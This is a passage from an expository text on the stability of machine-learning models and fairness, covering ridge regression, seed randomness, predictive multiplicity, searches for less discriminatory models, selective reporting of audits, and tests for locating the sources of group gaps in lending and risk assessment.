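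This guarantee applies to scores but not to the decisions based on them. Bousquet and Elisseeff point out that if the loss is 1 for a wrong decision and 0 for a right one, $\beta$ can only be 0 or 1, because a tiny change in the score can push somebody across the threshold. $\beta$ is 0 only if the method returns the same rule whatever the data. For example, a bank that refuses every applicant has a perfectly stable method, so stability is worth having only alongside accuracy and fairness.

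Some writers on fairness use "stability" in another sense. *A Comprehensive View of Fairness through Distributional Stability* (Taturyan, Laclau and Clémençon, 2026) keeps the model fixed and changes the make-up of the population. If a model approves 60 per cent of group A and 40 per cent of group B, its overall approval rate falls from 60 to 40 per cent as group B's share of the population grows from zero to 100 per cent. This fall of 20 percentage points is the approval gap between the groups. A model with no approval gap is stable in this sense even if refitting it would reverse many individual decisions.

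### Penalising large weights

*Ridge regression* adds the penalty $\lambda(w_1^2+w_2^2)$ to the average squared error. With $\lambda=0.1$, both weights in the bank's example are 0.24 before the data change and become 0.33 and 0.15 afterward. The penalty lowers the condition number from 199 to 19.

| Income | Residence | Least squares, before | Least squares, after | Ridge, before | Ridge, after |
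|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.48 |
| +1 | +0.8 | 0.45 | 0.65 | 0.43 | 0.45 |
| +1 | −1 | 0 | 2.00 | 0 | 0.18 |

This stability introduces bias, because the penalty applies equally to real and chance differences between the two features. If 0.51 and 0.49 are the true correlations, the high earner in the poor district should score 2.0 but scores 0.18. The bank would barely notice this in its overall results, because least squares explains 27 per cent of the variation in repayment and ridge regression explains 25 per cent. The loss of accuracy falls mainly on people with unusual combinations of features.

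Deleting the residence score would also remove the instability, but the bank could then no longer measure and control the effect of residence.

### Collecting more data

More loans reduce the random error in the correlations. By the usual formula for least squares, the score of the high earner in the poor district has a standard error of about 0.87 with 200 loans and 0.09 with 20,000. With the bank's full files, a chance swing from 0 to 2.0 would therefore be very unlikely. But if the correlation between income and residence is even higher, at 0.9999, the standard error with 20,000 loans is back to 0.87.

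Collecting more loan records takes years, and older records may reflect an economy that has since changed. More records also don't reduce instability caused by an analyst's choices, since a different rule for filling in missing values can shift the correlations by 0.01 however many records there are. *Data as a Lever* (Ganesh, Hsu and Farnadi, 2026) treats such choices as selecting between neighbouring datasets, which differ in only a few records. On an income dataset with missing values, the share of people about whom equally good models could disagree varied from 14 to 24 per cent with the method used to fill them in.

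Even if its records are perfect, the bank sees each loan end only once, so a borrower with an 80 per cent chance of repaying appears in the data as either a repayment or a default. George, Needell and Ustun (2025), in *Observational Multiplicity*, estimate how much this luck affects each person's prediction. They fit a model, use its probabilities to simulate new repayments and defaults, refit the model to these, and repeat. The variance of a person's predicted probability across the refits measures how arbitrary the original prediction was. It tends to be larger for people whose chance of repaying is near 50 per cent and for people unlike anyone else in the data.

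The bank could pass the most arbitrary cases to a loan officer, or collect more data about similar people. But the estimate relies on the model it is meant to test. If the model wrongly gives everyone a probability of 0 or 1, the redrawn outcomes never vary, and the estimated arbitrariness is zero.

### Averaging several models

*Bagging* fits many models to random subsamples of the data and averages their predictions. It works best for methods whose fitted models can change a lot when the data changes slightly, such as decision trees, where the first split may be completely different. It does little for least squares, because the average over subsamples is close to a single fit to all the loans.

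A developer can also average several models trained with different random choices. If 25 models differ from their common average by independent random amounts, the average of the 25 varies a fifth as much as a single model. But averaging doesn't remove an error that all 25 share. The bank also has to run 25 models, and it can no longer show a refused applicant one simple set of weights. Bousquet and Elisseeff add that the lower variance from bagging isn't guaranteed to make predictions on new cases more accurate.

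### Neural networks trained twice on the same data

A neural network usually has many sets of weights that are almost equally good. Training starts from random weights and goes through the records in a random order, and a number called the *seed* determines both. Two developers who use the same data and program but different seeds can therefore end up with different models.

Ganesh, Chang and colleagues (2023), in *On The Impact of Machine Learning Randomness on Group Fairness*, asked whether the random starting weights or the random order of the training data matters more. They trained small networks to predict high incomes from census data, with 50 runs for each setting. Accuracy had settled by the hundredth pass through the data, but the gap in error rates between men and women kept rising and falling from one pass to the next. Runs with the same data order but different starting weights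 had gaps that rose and fell together, with an average correlation of 0.94. For runs with the same starting weights but different data orders, the average correlation was only 0.04.

The records a model has seen most recently have the strongest influence on the fairness gap. Rearranging the data for a single extra pass could narrow the gap about as well as established fairness methods do, or widen it, with little effect on overall accuracy. This gives a dishonest developer an easy way to pass an audit. Developers can also measure the instability with little compute, because the spread of gaps across the passes of one run closely matched the spread across 200 separate runs. A developer who reports only the gap from the final pass is in effect picking one at random.

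The effect also appears in much larger models. In *Fairness Beyond a Single Run*, Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and Parthasarathy (2026) adapted a speech recognition model with two billion parameters six times on 460 hours of recordings, starting from the same weights but using a different seed each time. On recordings similar to the training data, the six models' error rates differed by at most 0.04 percentage points, so the models would have looked interchangeable in the usual check. On Common Voice, a different collection of recordings, their error rates differed by up to 8.57 points.

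On a third set of recordings, the error rate for Black speakers varied by 4.68 points between seeds. The usual confidence interval, calculated from a single run, was 1.76 points wide because it reflects the choice of test recordings but not the randomness of training. In a comparison of three seeds and three levels of audio compression, the seed accounted for 85 per cent of the variation in the gap between ethnic groups, and compression for 8 per cent. For the gender and age gaps, compression accounted for about 90 per cent.

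Increasing the training data from 100 to 460 hours widened the spread between seeds by 37 per cent, but with 960 hours of more varied recordings, the seed had a larger effect than compression in only 6 of 30 comparisons, down from 23. Ginjala and colleagues recommend treating a difference between two systems as meaningful only if it exceeds the spread between seeds, though they estimated that spread from just six runs.

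### Fairness constraints that depend on the sample

A developer can require a model to keep the gap between two groups below some limit in the training data. This requirement can itself be unstable, because the gap is often calculated from few people. In the first example, 40 of the bank's 200 applicants were qualified members of group B, and the bank approved 28 of them. One more approval would raise their approval rate by 2.5 percentage points, and the rate has a standard error of about 7 points. A method that forces the opportunity gap to zero in this sample partly fits the model to those 40 people.

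Friedler, Scheidegger and colleagues (2018) drew attention to the problem in *A comparative study of fairness-enhancing interventions in machine learning*. They tested several fairness methods on five datasets, randomly splitting each into training and test data ten times. The fairness results varied surprisingly widely between splits. On the Adult income data, the method that perhaps best balanced accuracy with fairness by sex also had a large spread. They recommended reporting results for several splits instead of one.

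Each new division of the data changes both the records used to train the model and the people used to test it, so those results cannot show whether the models changed or only the test group did. *From Fragile to Certified* (2025) separates the two causes by comparing models refitted on different samples of 1,000 records with a single model tested on different samples of 1,000.

Huang and Vishnoi (*Stable and Fair Classification*, 2019) had already kept the test data fixed. They trained three existing fairness methods on 50 random samples of the Adult data, then added a penalty on large weights to each method. They also proved that the penalised methods have a uniform stability proportional to $1/(\lambda m)$, as in the problem without a fairness constraint. The table shows the lower of the two groups' approval rates (the share predicted to have a high income) divided by the higher, so 1 means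 equal rates. The figure after ± is the standard deviation over the 50 samples.

| Method and characteristic | Ratio without penalty | Ratio with $\lambda=0.05$ | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zafar, sex | 0.331 ± 0.041 | 0.469 ± 0.009 | 84.4 → 83.6 |
| Zafar, race | 0.577 ± 0.031 | 0.761 ± 0.012 | 84.4 → 83.8 |
| Kamishima, sex | 0.266 ± 0.011 | 0.128 ± 0.005 | 85.0 → 83.5 |
| Kamishima, race | 0.571 ± 0.019 | 0.298 ± 0.015 | 85.0 → 83.5 |
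| Goel, sex | 0.275 ± 0.010 | 0.234 ± 0.008 | 85.0 → 83.9 |
| Goel, race | 0.558 ± 0.020 | 0.753 ± 0.013 | 84.9 → 83.5 |

The penalty reduced the spread in every row and lowered accuracy by at most 1.5 points, but in three of the six rows it also made the results less equal. With the penalty, the ratio for Kamishima's method varied less but was worse, so a developer has to check the level of fairness as well as its spread. Even the best ratio for sex was below a half, which is a poor result for methods designed to make approval rates equal.

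A few changed decisions can move the ratio. If a model predicts a high income for 250 of 3,000 women and 1,500 of 6,000 men, the ratio is 0.33. Predicting a high income for 30 more women raises it to 0.37. With Zafar's method and no penalty, two models trained on different samples disagreed about 70 of roughly 9,000 people on average, or less than 1 per cent. A moderate penalty of 0.02 reduced this to 25 people.

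Part of the variability that Friedler's team found may have come from poor tuning. *FairPrep* (2019) could not reproduce their results directly, but found similar variability with the methods on their default settings. It criticised the team for tuning the fairness methods but not the ordinary models that some of those methods rely on. *FFB*, a 2023 benchmark, still warned that minor differences in preparing and dividing the data can significantly change results. In the experiments on data order, the variation between runs also persisted under three well-known methods for reducing bias.

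Recent experiments suggest that this instability is worst in small samples. *Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?* (2026) found that the random seed mattered little compared with the choice of fairness method, except on a dataset with only 400 test records. *Individual Fairness via Local Predictive Consistency* (2026) tested a penalty meant to make a model treat similar people alike. Across five seeds, a stronger penalty consistently made their treatment more alike on two small datasets, but on one of them it also lowered accuracy and made it more variable.

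Some fairness corrections hardly depend on the random seed. *Fairness Theatre* (2026) applied a correction to the predictions of a vendor's early warning system with 20 different seeds. The results for gender and residency status were identical in every run, and the results for age varied only slightly, in the smallest group, the 778 people of unknown age. The correction for residency status changed 706 predictions in each run, all for people in the international group. The seed cannot change which group is corrected, because the method selects it by counting the members of each group in the dataset.

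## How often equally accurate models disagree, and who bears the disagreement

A developer who retrains a model with a new random seed, or on a slightly different sample, often gets one that is just as accurate overall but decides differently about some people. This is called *predictive multiplicity*. Suppose the bank trains ten equally accurate models, and seven of them approve a particular applicant while three refuse. The bank will use only one of the ten, so whether the applicant gets the loan depends on a choice that has nothing to do with the applicant.

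A *Rashomon set* is the set of models whose loss is within a small margin of the best model's loss. The name comes from Akira Kurosawa's 1950 film *Rashomon*, in which several people give credible but incompatible accounts of the same crime.

### Measuring disagreement

In 2020 Marx, Calmon and Ustun measured predictive multiplicity by *ambiguity*, the share of people about whom at least two models in a set of equally accurate models disagree. Ambiguity never falls as models are added to the set, and it counts a person the same way whether one model differs from the rest or the models split evenly. In 2021 Black and Fredrikson examined an extreme case, leave-one-out unfairness, in which the decision about one person depends on whether the training data include some other person.

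*Self-consistency*, a measure from Cooper and colleagues, takes the size of the split into account. It is the chance that two models drawn at random agree about a person. Cooper's team defined it for models trained on different samples of the same size. Singh and Castillo (2026), in *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment*, extended it to any finite pool of models. If $a$ out of $K$ models approve a person, then

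$$SC=\frac{\binom{a}{2}+\binom{K-a}{2}}{\binom{K}{2}}$$

Ten models form 45 pairs. If seven approve, 21 pairs agree on approval and 3 agree on refusal, so self-consistency is 24/45, or 0.53.

| Models approving, out of 10 | Pairs that agree, out of 45 | Self-consistency |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 45 | 1.00 |
| 9 | 36 | 0.80 |
| 8 | 29 | 0.64 |
| 7 | 24 | 0.53 |
| 6 | 21 | 0.47 |
| 5 | 20 | 0.44 |

The lowest possible value for ten models is 0.44, so 0.53 is close to a coin toss, even though 70 per cent of the models approve.

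Accuracy limits how much models can disagree. Singh and Castillo prove that if $K$ models are wrong about a share $L$ of people on average, and $\mu=KL$ is a whole number, then average self-consistency is at least

$$1-\frac{\mu(K-\mu)}{\binom{K}{2}}$$

For ten models that are each wrong about 20 per cent of people, the minimum self-consistency is $1-16/45$, or 0.64. This occurs only if exactly two models are wrong about each person. If all ten are wrong about the same people, self-consistency is 1. High self-consistency may therefore mean only that the models make the same mistakes.

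### How much models disagree in practice

Disagreement varies widely between tasks. In *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models*, Lockfisch, Schwethelm and colleagues (2025) trained 1,500 neural networks on medical images. Their main experiment covered five kinds of image and four network designs. For each combination, they trained 50 networks that differed only in the random starting weights of the last layer, and counted a prediction as unstable if any of the 50 disagreed. The share of unstable predictions ranged from 1.2 per cent for one design on blood cells to 50 per cent for another on breast ultrasounds.

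These networks may not all have been equally good. Only two of the 1,000 in the main experiment were significantly less accurate than the best of their kind, but on breast ultrasounds the accuracy of one design varied by up to 16 percentage points. A test on a limited number of images can miss real differences, so some of the disagreement probably came from worse networks.

Better models tended to disagree less. On breast ultrasounds, a larger network raised accuracy from 84.7 to 89.1 per cent and the share of stable predictions by 12.8 percentage points. On X-rays, neither figure changed much, but predictions for about 5 per cent of the images switched between stable and unstable. A hospital that upgraded its X-ray model would therefore see similar overall results but change which patients received arbitrary predictions.

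Singh and Castillo found much less disagreement in a study of RisCanvi, a tool that prisons in Catalonia have used since 2009 to estimate whether inmates will reoffend. They used records of about 17,500 releases to build 78 scoring models that add up whole-number points. On the 1,881 people released in 2019, two models drawn at random agreed 91 per cent of the time. All 78 agreed on nearly 70 per cent of the people. On the rest, two models must have agreed about 70 per cent of the time on average, as they would if 64 models gave one answer and 14 gave the other.

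The models gave quite different weights to the same features but disagreed mostly about people near the threshold. They were also wrong about many of the same people. The study's ordinary scoring models were only 65 per cent accurate on these releases, and 78 models with that accuracy could in theory have had an average self-consistency as low as 0.54.

Singh and Castillo note that earlier researchers often found substantial disagreement on standard datasets, including Compas. Singh and Castillo's own pool was more restricted, because every model had to raise the risk score for adverse facts, lower it for progress in rehabilitation, and have similarly small differences in error rates between groups. These requirements may have removed the most unusual models, and if so, the requirements are themselves useful safeguards.

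How developers prepare the data also affects disagreement. Ganesh and colleagues showed this by filling in missing values in different ways. More surprisingly, they found that when two versions of a dataset differ in a few records, the one that is harder to classify tends to produce less disagreement. This happens when the developer accepts every model below the same fixed loss, because fewer models meet that standard on the harder version. A developer can therefore lower ambiguity by choosing the harder version, so low ambiguity does not prove that the data are good.

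### One model on different hardware

Even if a bank chooses one model and never retrains it, the model's calculations can vary because different chips and settings round numbers differently. Zhang and Chu (2026), in *Same Model, Different People*, tested whether this affects decisions and fairness audits. They kept each model, its records, its threshold and the audit program fixed, and varied only how the computer ran the model. The tasks were predicting income, employment, mortgage approval and hospital readmission.

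A language model with four billion parameters made 204,204 decisions using strict 32-bit arithmetic on each of three processors, and all of them matched its decisions with more precise 64-bit arithmetic. A common faster setting, which rounds numbers before multiplying them, changed 41 decisions on one processor and 39 on another. Only 22 records were affected on both, so the choice of processor partly determined whose decisions changed.

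These small changes in arithmetic did not alter any audit verdict under the tests Zhang and Chu had chosen in advance. When they weighted the records to represent the population, however, one gap moved from 4.999 percentage points to 5.01 or 5.03, just over the limit of 5.

More aggressive shortcuts had larger effects. Running the same language model in an 8-bit format, which also rounds its weights, changed 3,654 decisions, or 1.8 per cent. In this format, a larger 24-billion-parameter model classified 54 per cent of people as employed, up from 45 per cent. The approval gap between men and women fell from 5.7 to 4.2 points, so the model passed an audit it had previously failed.

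However, the 8-bit version was not clearly fairer. When Zhang and Chu adjusted the threshold so that both versions selected the same number of people, the gap was 5.4 points and the model failed again. No configuration changed a verdict under the four-fifths rule, a US guideline that treats a selection rate below 80 per cent of the most-selected group's rate as a sign of adverse impact. At the thresholds fixed in advance, the only pass-or-fail verdicts that changed were already uncertain because of sampling error.

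### When arbitrary decisions become discriminatory

Suppose the bank's models split evenly over 10 per cent of the applicants in each group. Whichever model the bank uses, it will refuse about 5 per cent of each group for no good reason. Those applicants can legitimately complain that the decisions are arbitrary, but the decisions aren't discriminatory, because neither group is worse off than the other.

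Disagreement between models can fall mainly on one group even when every model approves both groups at the same rate. Suppose that all the models approve 55 per cent of group A and 40 per cent of group B. They disagree about another 10 per cent of group A and 40 per cent of group B, and each model approves about half of these disputed cases in each group. Each model then approves about 60 per cent of both groups, but an applicant in group B is four times as likely as one in group A to have an outcome that depends on which model is chosen.

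Whether this harms group B depends on how many of the split cases are qualified. A qualified applicant loses when a certain approval becomes a matter of chance, while an unqualified applicant gains a chance of approval. If most of the split cases are qualified, the models wrongly refuse more of group B's good borrowers, which fits the definition of indirect discrimination unless the bank can justify it. If the split cases are evenly mixed, group B may lose no approvals overall, but its members still get less reliable decisions, which is also unequal treatment even though it does not show up in the approval gap.

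There is a mathematical reason to expect instability to fall on small groups. George and colleagues consider two groups whose features have nothing in common, with everyone in a group having identical features. If the model gives the $n$ members of a group a probability $p$, the variance of that probability when chance produces different training outcomes is approximately

$$\frac{p(1-p)}{n}$$

At $p=0.8$, the standard deviation is 0.4 percentage points for a group of 10,000 and 4 points for a group of 100. A borderline applicant in the small group is therefore much more likely to cross the threshold by luck. In practice the difference would usually be smaller, because groups share features and a model can apply what it learns from one group to another.

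George and colleagues also examined 13 million US home loans, using a model that predicts missed payments. For 98 per cent of the loans, chance differences in the training data would typically move the prediction by less than one percentage point. The most arbitrary prediction had a standard deviation of about 15 points. Loans with a recorded missed payment were more likely to have arbitrary predictions, so a protected group with more missed payments could bear more of the instability, though this comparison does not establish that any protected group does.

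Zhang and Chu found that the default arithmetic on an Apple processor changed 31 of a small neural network's 75,763 employment predictions. The rounding errors were all in the same direction, so every change was from "not employed" to "employed". Among the people close enough below the threshold to be affected, the prediction changed for 27 of 38 men but only 4 of 33 women. This shows that disagreement can favour one group, but so few predictions changed that the effect on the overall gap has no practical importance.

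In the Catalan study, agreement was well above the theoretical minimum in every age, sex and nationality group, although the results for small groups were uncertain. The evidence that disagreement can be uneven is therefore stronger than the evidence that it commonly burdens protected groups.

### Gaps that come from variance

Cooper and colleagues argued that variation between models can confound measurements of fairness, because unstable predictions may account for most of an apparent gap between groups. Zhang and Chu summarise the lesson: conclusions about fairness can prove misleading once we consider how arbitrary individual decisions are.

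In a constructed example of how this can happen, each group has 100 qualified applicants. In group A, every model approves the same 92 and refuses the other 8. In group B, every model approves the same 52 and refuses the same 8, while 70 per cent of the models approve each of the remaining 40.

| Qualified applicants approved | Group A | Group B | Opportunity gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| By a typical single model | 92 | 80 | 12 points |
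| By a majority vote of many models | 92 | 92 | 0 points |

An auditor who tests one model will find an opportunity gap of 12 points. The gap comes entirely from variance, though the auditor might suspect biased labels or a proxy. For each of the 40 disputed applicants, most of the models recommend approval, so a majority vote removes the gap.

The gap is still harmful. The bank uses one model, and that model wrongly refuses 12 more qualified people in group B than in group A. Variance explains the refusals and suggests a remedy, but the applicants don't get their loans. A gap caused by variance can still be real discrimination, even if Cooper's argument is right.

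A bank could instead decline to automate any decision on which its models disagree, and send those cases to a loan officer. In this example, all 40 cases would come from group B. Those applicants would wait longer for a decision, and if the officer were prejudiced, the bank would have replaced arbitrary refusals with biased ones.

Singh and Castillo propose giving each inmate the lowest risk score that any model in the pool produces, on the principle that doubt should favour the person who faces punishment. Compared with their ordinary scoring models, this cut the share of non-reoffenders wrongly classed as reoffenders from 43 to 28 per cent, but raised the share of reoffenders missed from 17 to 31 per cent. The largest difference in false alarms between groups was only 0.5 points, but this may make the method look fairer than it is, since the difference in the training data was 14.2 points.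 The ordinary models' gap was also smaller than in the training data, at 2.5 points compared with 30.1.

The policy is easier to defend for prisons than for loans. An inmate loses liberty because of a false alarm, whereas a bank that lent to everyone approved by at least one of its models would make more bad loans and leave some borrowers with debt they could not repay.

### Small differences between people

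Predictive multiplicity concerns how different models treat the same person. *When a Small Change Makes a Big Difference* (Bambauer, Zarsky and Mayer, 2022) examines the reverse, in which one model treats two very similar people very differently. Its example uses the scoring system of a real risk assessment tool from Ohio. Alex and Barbara are unemployed neighbours arrested for the same nonviolent crime. Alex moved in seven months ago and Barbara six. Both get two points for unemployment, but Barbara gets a third for having moved recently, which raises her from low to medium risk. Under a California law that voters blocked before it took effect, Alex would generally have been released before seeing a judge, while Barbara could have been detained.

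Bambauer and colleagues treat this as a possible unfairness separate from discrimination. Alex and Barbara have the same sex, race and religion, so those characteristics cannot explain the difference in treatment. The closest comparison in American constitutional law is the review of laws that draw arbitrary distinctions between people, whether or not a protected group is involved.

They advise developers to detect and investigate such jumps but not remove them automatically. If a jump arose because the model fitted random noise, the developer should remove it. But if it really helps to predict the outcome, smoothing it away may make the model less accurate or introduce a different unfairness.

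This separation is right for Alex and Barbara, but it doesn't establish whether the rule discriminates against a group. The rule about recent moves may well affect renters or immigrants more than others, just as the bank's rule about three years at the same address did. A claim of indirect discrimination would depend on who gets the extra point and whether it is justified, so the rule could be discriminatory even if the score rose smoothly with each month. A sharp cut-off that affects all groups alike may be arbitrary without discriminating.

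### Searching for a less discriminatory model

Disagreement also has benefits. If five lenders use the same model, a qualified applicant it wrongly refuses cannot borrow from any of them. If they use five different models that each wrongly refuse 20 per cent of qualified applicants, and the errors are independent, all five will refuse only about 3 in 10,000 of those applicants. Real models share many errors, so the benefit would be smaller. This benefit is one reason Ganesh and colleagues do not recommend minimising disagreement in every case.

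A developer can also reduce discrimination by choosing among equally accurate models. If one has an approval gap of 3 points and another 12, the bank loses no accuracy by choosing the first. US law already contains the idea of a *less discriminatory alternative*, under which a business that justifies a policy with unequal effects can still be liable if another policy would serve its needs as well with less disparity.

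Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas (2024), in *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?*, examine how far this search can go. A business might object that accuracy and equal approval rates conflict whenever different shares of the groups qualify. They show that the conflict is unavoidable only for very accurate models. They define a model's utility $U$ as the share of qualified people it approves minus $\lambda$ times the share of unqualified people it approves. A model with no approval gap and at least the same utility exists whenever $U$ is no higher than

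$$U^*=1-\min\left[\frac{n_A}{n_+},\frac{\lambda n_B}{n_-}\right](b_A-b_B)$$

Here $n_A$ and $n_B$ are the sizes of the groups, $n_+$ and $n_-$ are the numbers of qualified and unqualified people, and $b_A$ and $b_B$ are the shares of each group who qualify, where $b_A$ is larger than $b_B$.

In the first example, 50 of 100 applicants in group A and 40 of 100 in group B qualified. With $\lambda=1$, the limit is $1-0.909\times0.1$, or 0.91. The bank approved 73 of the 90 qualified applicants and 27 of the 110 unqualified ones, so its utility was 0.57. This is far below the limit, so the bank cannot blame its approval gap on the pursuit of accuracy. But the theorem assumes perfect knowledge of who qualifies, and does not guarantee that the bank could use its application forms to find an equally useful model with a smaller gap.

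The business might also object that finding the least discriminatory model is too hard. The problem is NP-hard in general, so nobody knows an efficient way to solve it exactly. However, Laufer and colleagues show that, with full information about the population, an efficient method can come as close to the best solution as desired. One could therefore reasonably expect a business to find a good alternative, even if not the best one.

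They also tested a very simple search. They trained many versions of each model on random resamples of the data or with different seeds, picked the version with the smallest gap on one set of records, and measured its gap on another set. The table compares the chosen version with the average one on the Adult income data. The last column shows how often the chosen version also had the smallest gap on the second set.

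| Model and what varied | Change in gap (points) | Change in utility (points) | Correct choice (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree, sample | −4.5 | −1.1 | 73 |
| Logistic regression, sample | −1.7 | −1.9 | 64 |
| Random forest, seed | −0.6 | +1.3 | 30 |
| Random forest, sample | −1.0 | +1.2 | 37 |

All four reductions in the gap were statistically significant, but three were small, and logistic regression lost more utility than it gained in equality. On the much smaller German credit data, the search produced no significant improvement. Retraining is an easy first step, but these results give little reason to expect it to remove a large gap.

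Businesses also worry that the search has no natural end, because the next model might always be better. *Statistical Guarantees in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (Hays, Laufer and colleagues, 2026) gives a stopping rule. The business takes an upper limit on the chance that the next model will beat the best so far, multiplies it by an upper limit on the expected improvement, and stops when the product is below the smallest improvement it would pay for.

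A simplified version shows why the limit falls. After training 100 models independently, we can be 95 per cent confident that the next one has less than about a 3 per cent chance of being the best yet. If the smallest gap so far is 6 points, the next model can reduce it by at most 6, so the expected gain is below 0.18 points. The actual rule is more cautious because its guarantee must hold whenever the business decides to stop.

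Hays and colleagues retrained models on income, employment and mortgage data, and found that approval gaps often varied by about 20 points while accuracy usually varied by less than 5. After about 60 models, each additional model reduced the gap by only hundredths of a percentage point on average. Training cost about $0.00004 per model. These figures make it hard to argue that a basic search is too expensive. But the samples had only 3,000 records, and lenders with millions would probably pay more per model and have less variation to choose from.

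### Choosing the model that passes

The same procedure can hide discrimination. If a business trains many models and reports only the one with the smallest gap, that model may be fairer, or its gap may look small by chance. Black, Gillis and Hall, in *D-Hacking*, compare this with "p-hacking", in which researchers try many analyses and publish the one that gives a significant result. A business can hide discrimination this way by accident or on purpose.

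Suppose ten models all have a true approval gap of 10 points, and random error in measuring it has a standard deviation of 3 points. The smallest of the ten measured gaps will be about 5.4 points on average. With 100 models, it will be about 2.5 points. The more models the business tests, the fairer its chosen model will look, even though the true gap is still 10 points.

Black and colleagues demonstrated the danger with mortgage data from Boston. They trained four types of model to reduce the approval gap between men and women, and repeated the experiment with ten random splits of the data into training and test sets.

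| Model | Average gap over ten divisions (%) | Gap on one selected division (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 10.6 | 12.8 |
| Logistic regression | 20.1 | 6.7 |
| Random forest | 9.5 | 10.9 |
| Support vector machine | 9.0 | 8.4 |

Logistic regression had by far the largest gap on average, but the smallest on the division where it did best. A lender that reported only that division could present the worst method as the fairest. In another test, logistic regression's gap was 8.7 points in one part of Boston and 30.6 in another, so a lender could also mislead by choosing where to run the test.

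To tell a real improvement from a lucky one, Laufer and colleagues measured the chosen model again on records that played no part in choosing it. This check is harder in court, because both sides may already have seen all the data. A plaintiff could propose a rule that approves everyone in the old data who repaid and every applicant in the new data. The rule would be perfectly accurate on the old data and have no approval gap on the new data, but it would be useless to a lender. Laufer and colleagues therefore argue that courts should ask how an alternative can reasonably be expected to perform in future, and be wary of unnecessarily complex models.

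Black and colleagues recommend that developers register their fairness tests in advance and document every analysis they run. Zhang and Chu add that the auditor, not the company under audit, should specify the permitted hardware and numerical settings before seeing any scores.

Full documentation carries a legal risk for honest developers. In the random forest experiments, a sensible search procedure failed more than 60 per cent of the time to pick the model that later had the smallest gap. Some legal scholars have suggested penalising businesses that considered and rejected a less discriminatory model. Laufer and colleagues advise against this, because a business searching in good faith will often reject such models without knowing it. A penalty would also discourage developers from keeping records that could expose selective reporting.

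## Finding out which source is at work

An auditor who finds an opportunity gap of 20 points at the bank does not yet know whether to correct the labels, change the cleaning rules or replace the model. The size of the gap may also be uncertain. In the first example, which has only 50 qualified applicants in group A and 40 in group B, the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 3.5 to 36.5 points.

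A gap can arise even when the labels, the cleaning and the model are all sound. A bank might know, for example, that each applicant has either a 90 or a 60 per cent chance of repaying, and approve everyone above 80 per cent. If 70 of 100 applicants in group A and 30 of 100 in group B have the higher chance, the bank approves 63 of the 81 people in group A who would repay (78 per cent) and 27 of the 69 in group B (39 per cent). The opportunity gap is 39 points, although the bank applies one rule to correct probabilities. *Reconciling Legal and Empirical Conceptions of Disparate Impact* (Grossman, Nyarko and Goel) concludes from this problem that gaps in error rates are generally unsuitable for assessing disparate impact. Such gaps can still be a useful reason to investigate, because better features might show which of the people at 60 per cent would repay.

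### Four tests

The auditor should test the labels first, because the other tests usually measure errors against them. This requires an independent measure of the outcome, like the diagnoses that Obermeyer's team compared with health costs. If the bank trained its model on loan officers' decisions, it could look up how refused applicants repaid loans from other lenders. If people with similar files repaid equally often in both groups, but the officers had refused those in group B more often, the labels are biased against group B.

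Such a measure is often missing. *Using Machine Bias to Measure Human Bias* (2024) notes that organisations typically cannot check whether mistaken decisions fall more heavily on one group, because they have no record of what the correct decisions would have been. The second measure may itself be biased, for example if the other lenders charged group B more interest. A mismatch also does not reveal its cause. The source is past discrimination if the officers were prejudiced, but curation if the project team chose a poor target, so the auditor has to find out how the labels were produced.

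To test curation, the bank reruns its pipeline with other defensible choices, as in a multiverse analysis. It might keep the loans with incomplete addresses, or count a loan as defaulted after three missed instalments instead of one. If changing one choice shrinks the gap considerably, that choice contributes to it. The bank should evaluate every version on the same applicants and against the same outcome, because changing the test could itself change the gap. The reruns don't show which version is correct. They also can't recover people or facts that nobody recorded, so a gap that persists in every version may still come from curation.

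An auditor can test for instability by retraining the model on resampled data and with new seeds. If the gap between groups is 2 points in some models and 22 in others, the figure for any one model is partly luck. The auditor should also compare a typical model with the majority vote of all the models, since a vote can remove a gap that each individual model has. A gap that persists across the retrained models and in their vote is probably not due to instability, but it could still come from the labels or the cleaning, because every resample contains the same faults.

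The remaining test changes the type of model and keeps the data, features and labels fixed. If a model that gives recent immigrants their own credit-history slope is just as accurate and has a smaller gap, the single slope was at fault. If no alternative helps, the auditor may not have tried the right one. A smaller gap does not show that the labels are unbiased, because a more flexible model may copy the officers' prejudices more exactly. Laufer and colleagues deliberately take the dataset and the target as given in their search for less discriminatory models, and point out that a plaintiff could challenge both.

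These tests rarely divide a gap into shares that add up to the whole. Suppose an applicant scores 0.75 when the threshold is 0.80. Correcting the labels might raise the score to 0.82, and restoring the deleted loans might raise it to 0.81. Either repair would reverse the refusal, so both tests count it. An applicant who scores 0.70 may need both repairs, so neither test would count that refusal. The auditor should therefore report the gap after each repair alone and after all of them together.

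### Bias, variance and noise

Chen, Johansson and Sontag (2018), in *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?*, offer a more formal way to separate some of these causes. They split each group's expected error into noise $N$, bias $B$ and variance $V$. For groups 1 and 2,

$$\text{error}_1=N_1+B_1+V_1$$

$$\text{gap}=\bigl|(N_1-N_2)+(B_1-B_2)+(V_1-V_2)\bigr|$$

Noise is the error that remains even with the best possible prediction from the available features. The other two terms depend on a majority vote for each person among models trained on many samples. Bias is the error added when that vote differs from the best possible prediction, and variance is the error added when individual models differ from the vote. For yes-or-no decisions, the formula subtracts variance wherever the vote is wrong, because a model that disagrees with a wrong vote is right. In the earlier example, where a majority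 vote removed a 12-point gap, the whole gap is variance.

Each part suggests a different remedy. If bias differs between the groups, the type of model is probably too rigid for one group, and a more flexible model may help. If variance differs, the developer can collect more records, especially from the group with the larger variance. If noise differs, the developer needs new features. Chen and colleagues prove that, without new features, a model can equalise the groups' errors only by adding bias or variance to the best possible predictions, which usually makes them worse for some people.

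They applied this to the Adult data, using a blind random forest to predict who earned over $50,000. It missed 38.8 per cent of the high-earning men and 44.8 per cent of the high-earning women, an opportunity gap of 6 points. In a separate test, increasing the training data from 1,000 to 10,000 records cut the gap by 40 per cent, which suggests that much of the gap in small samples was variance. They extrapolated that unlimited data would leave a gap of about 4 points, which must come from bias or noise. But the margins of error were 2.6 points for men and 6.4 for women, so the 6-point gap is not clearly different from zero.

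The gap between men and women is much clearer for the opposite error. The model wrongly predicted a high income for 11.1 per cent of low-earning men and 3.3 per cent of low-earning women. Extrapolating to unlimited data still left a gap of about 8 points, so more records of the same kind would not remove it.

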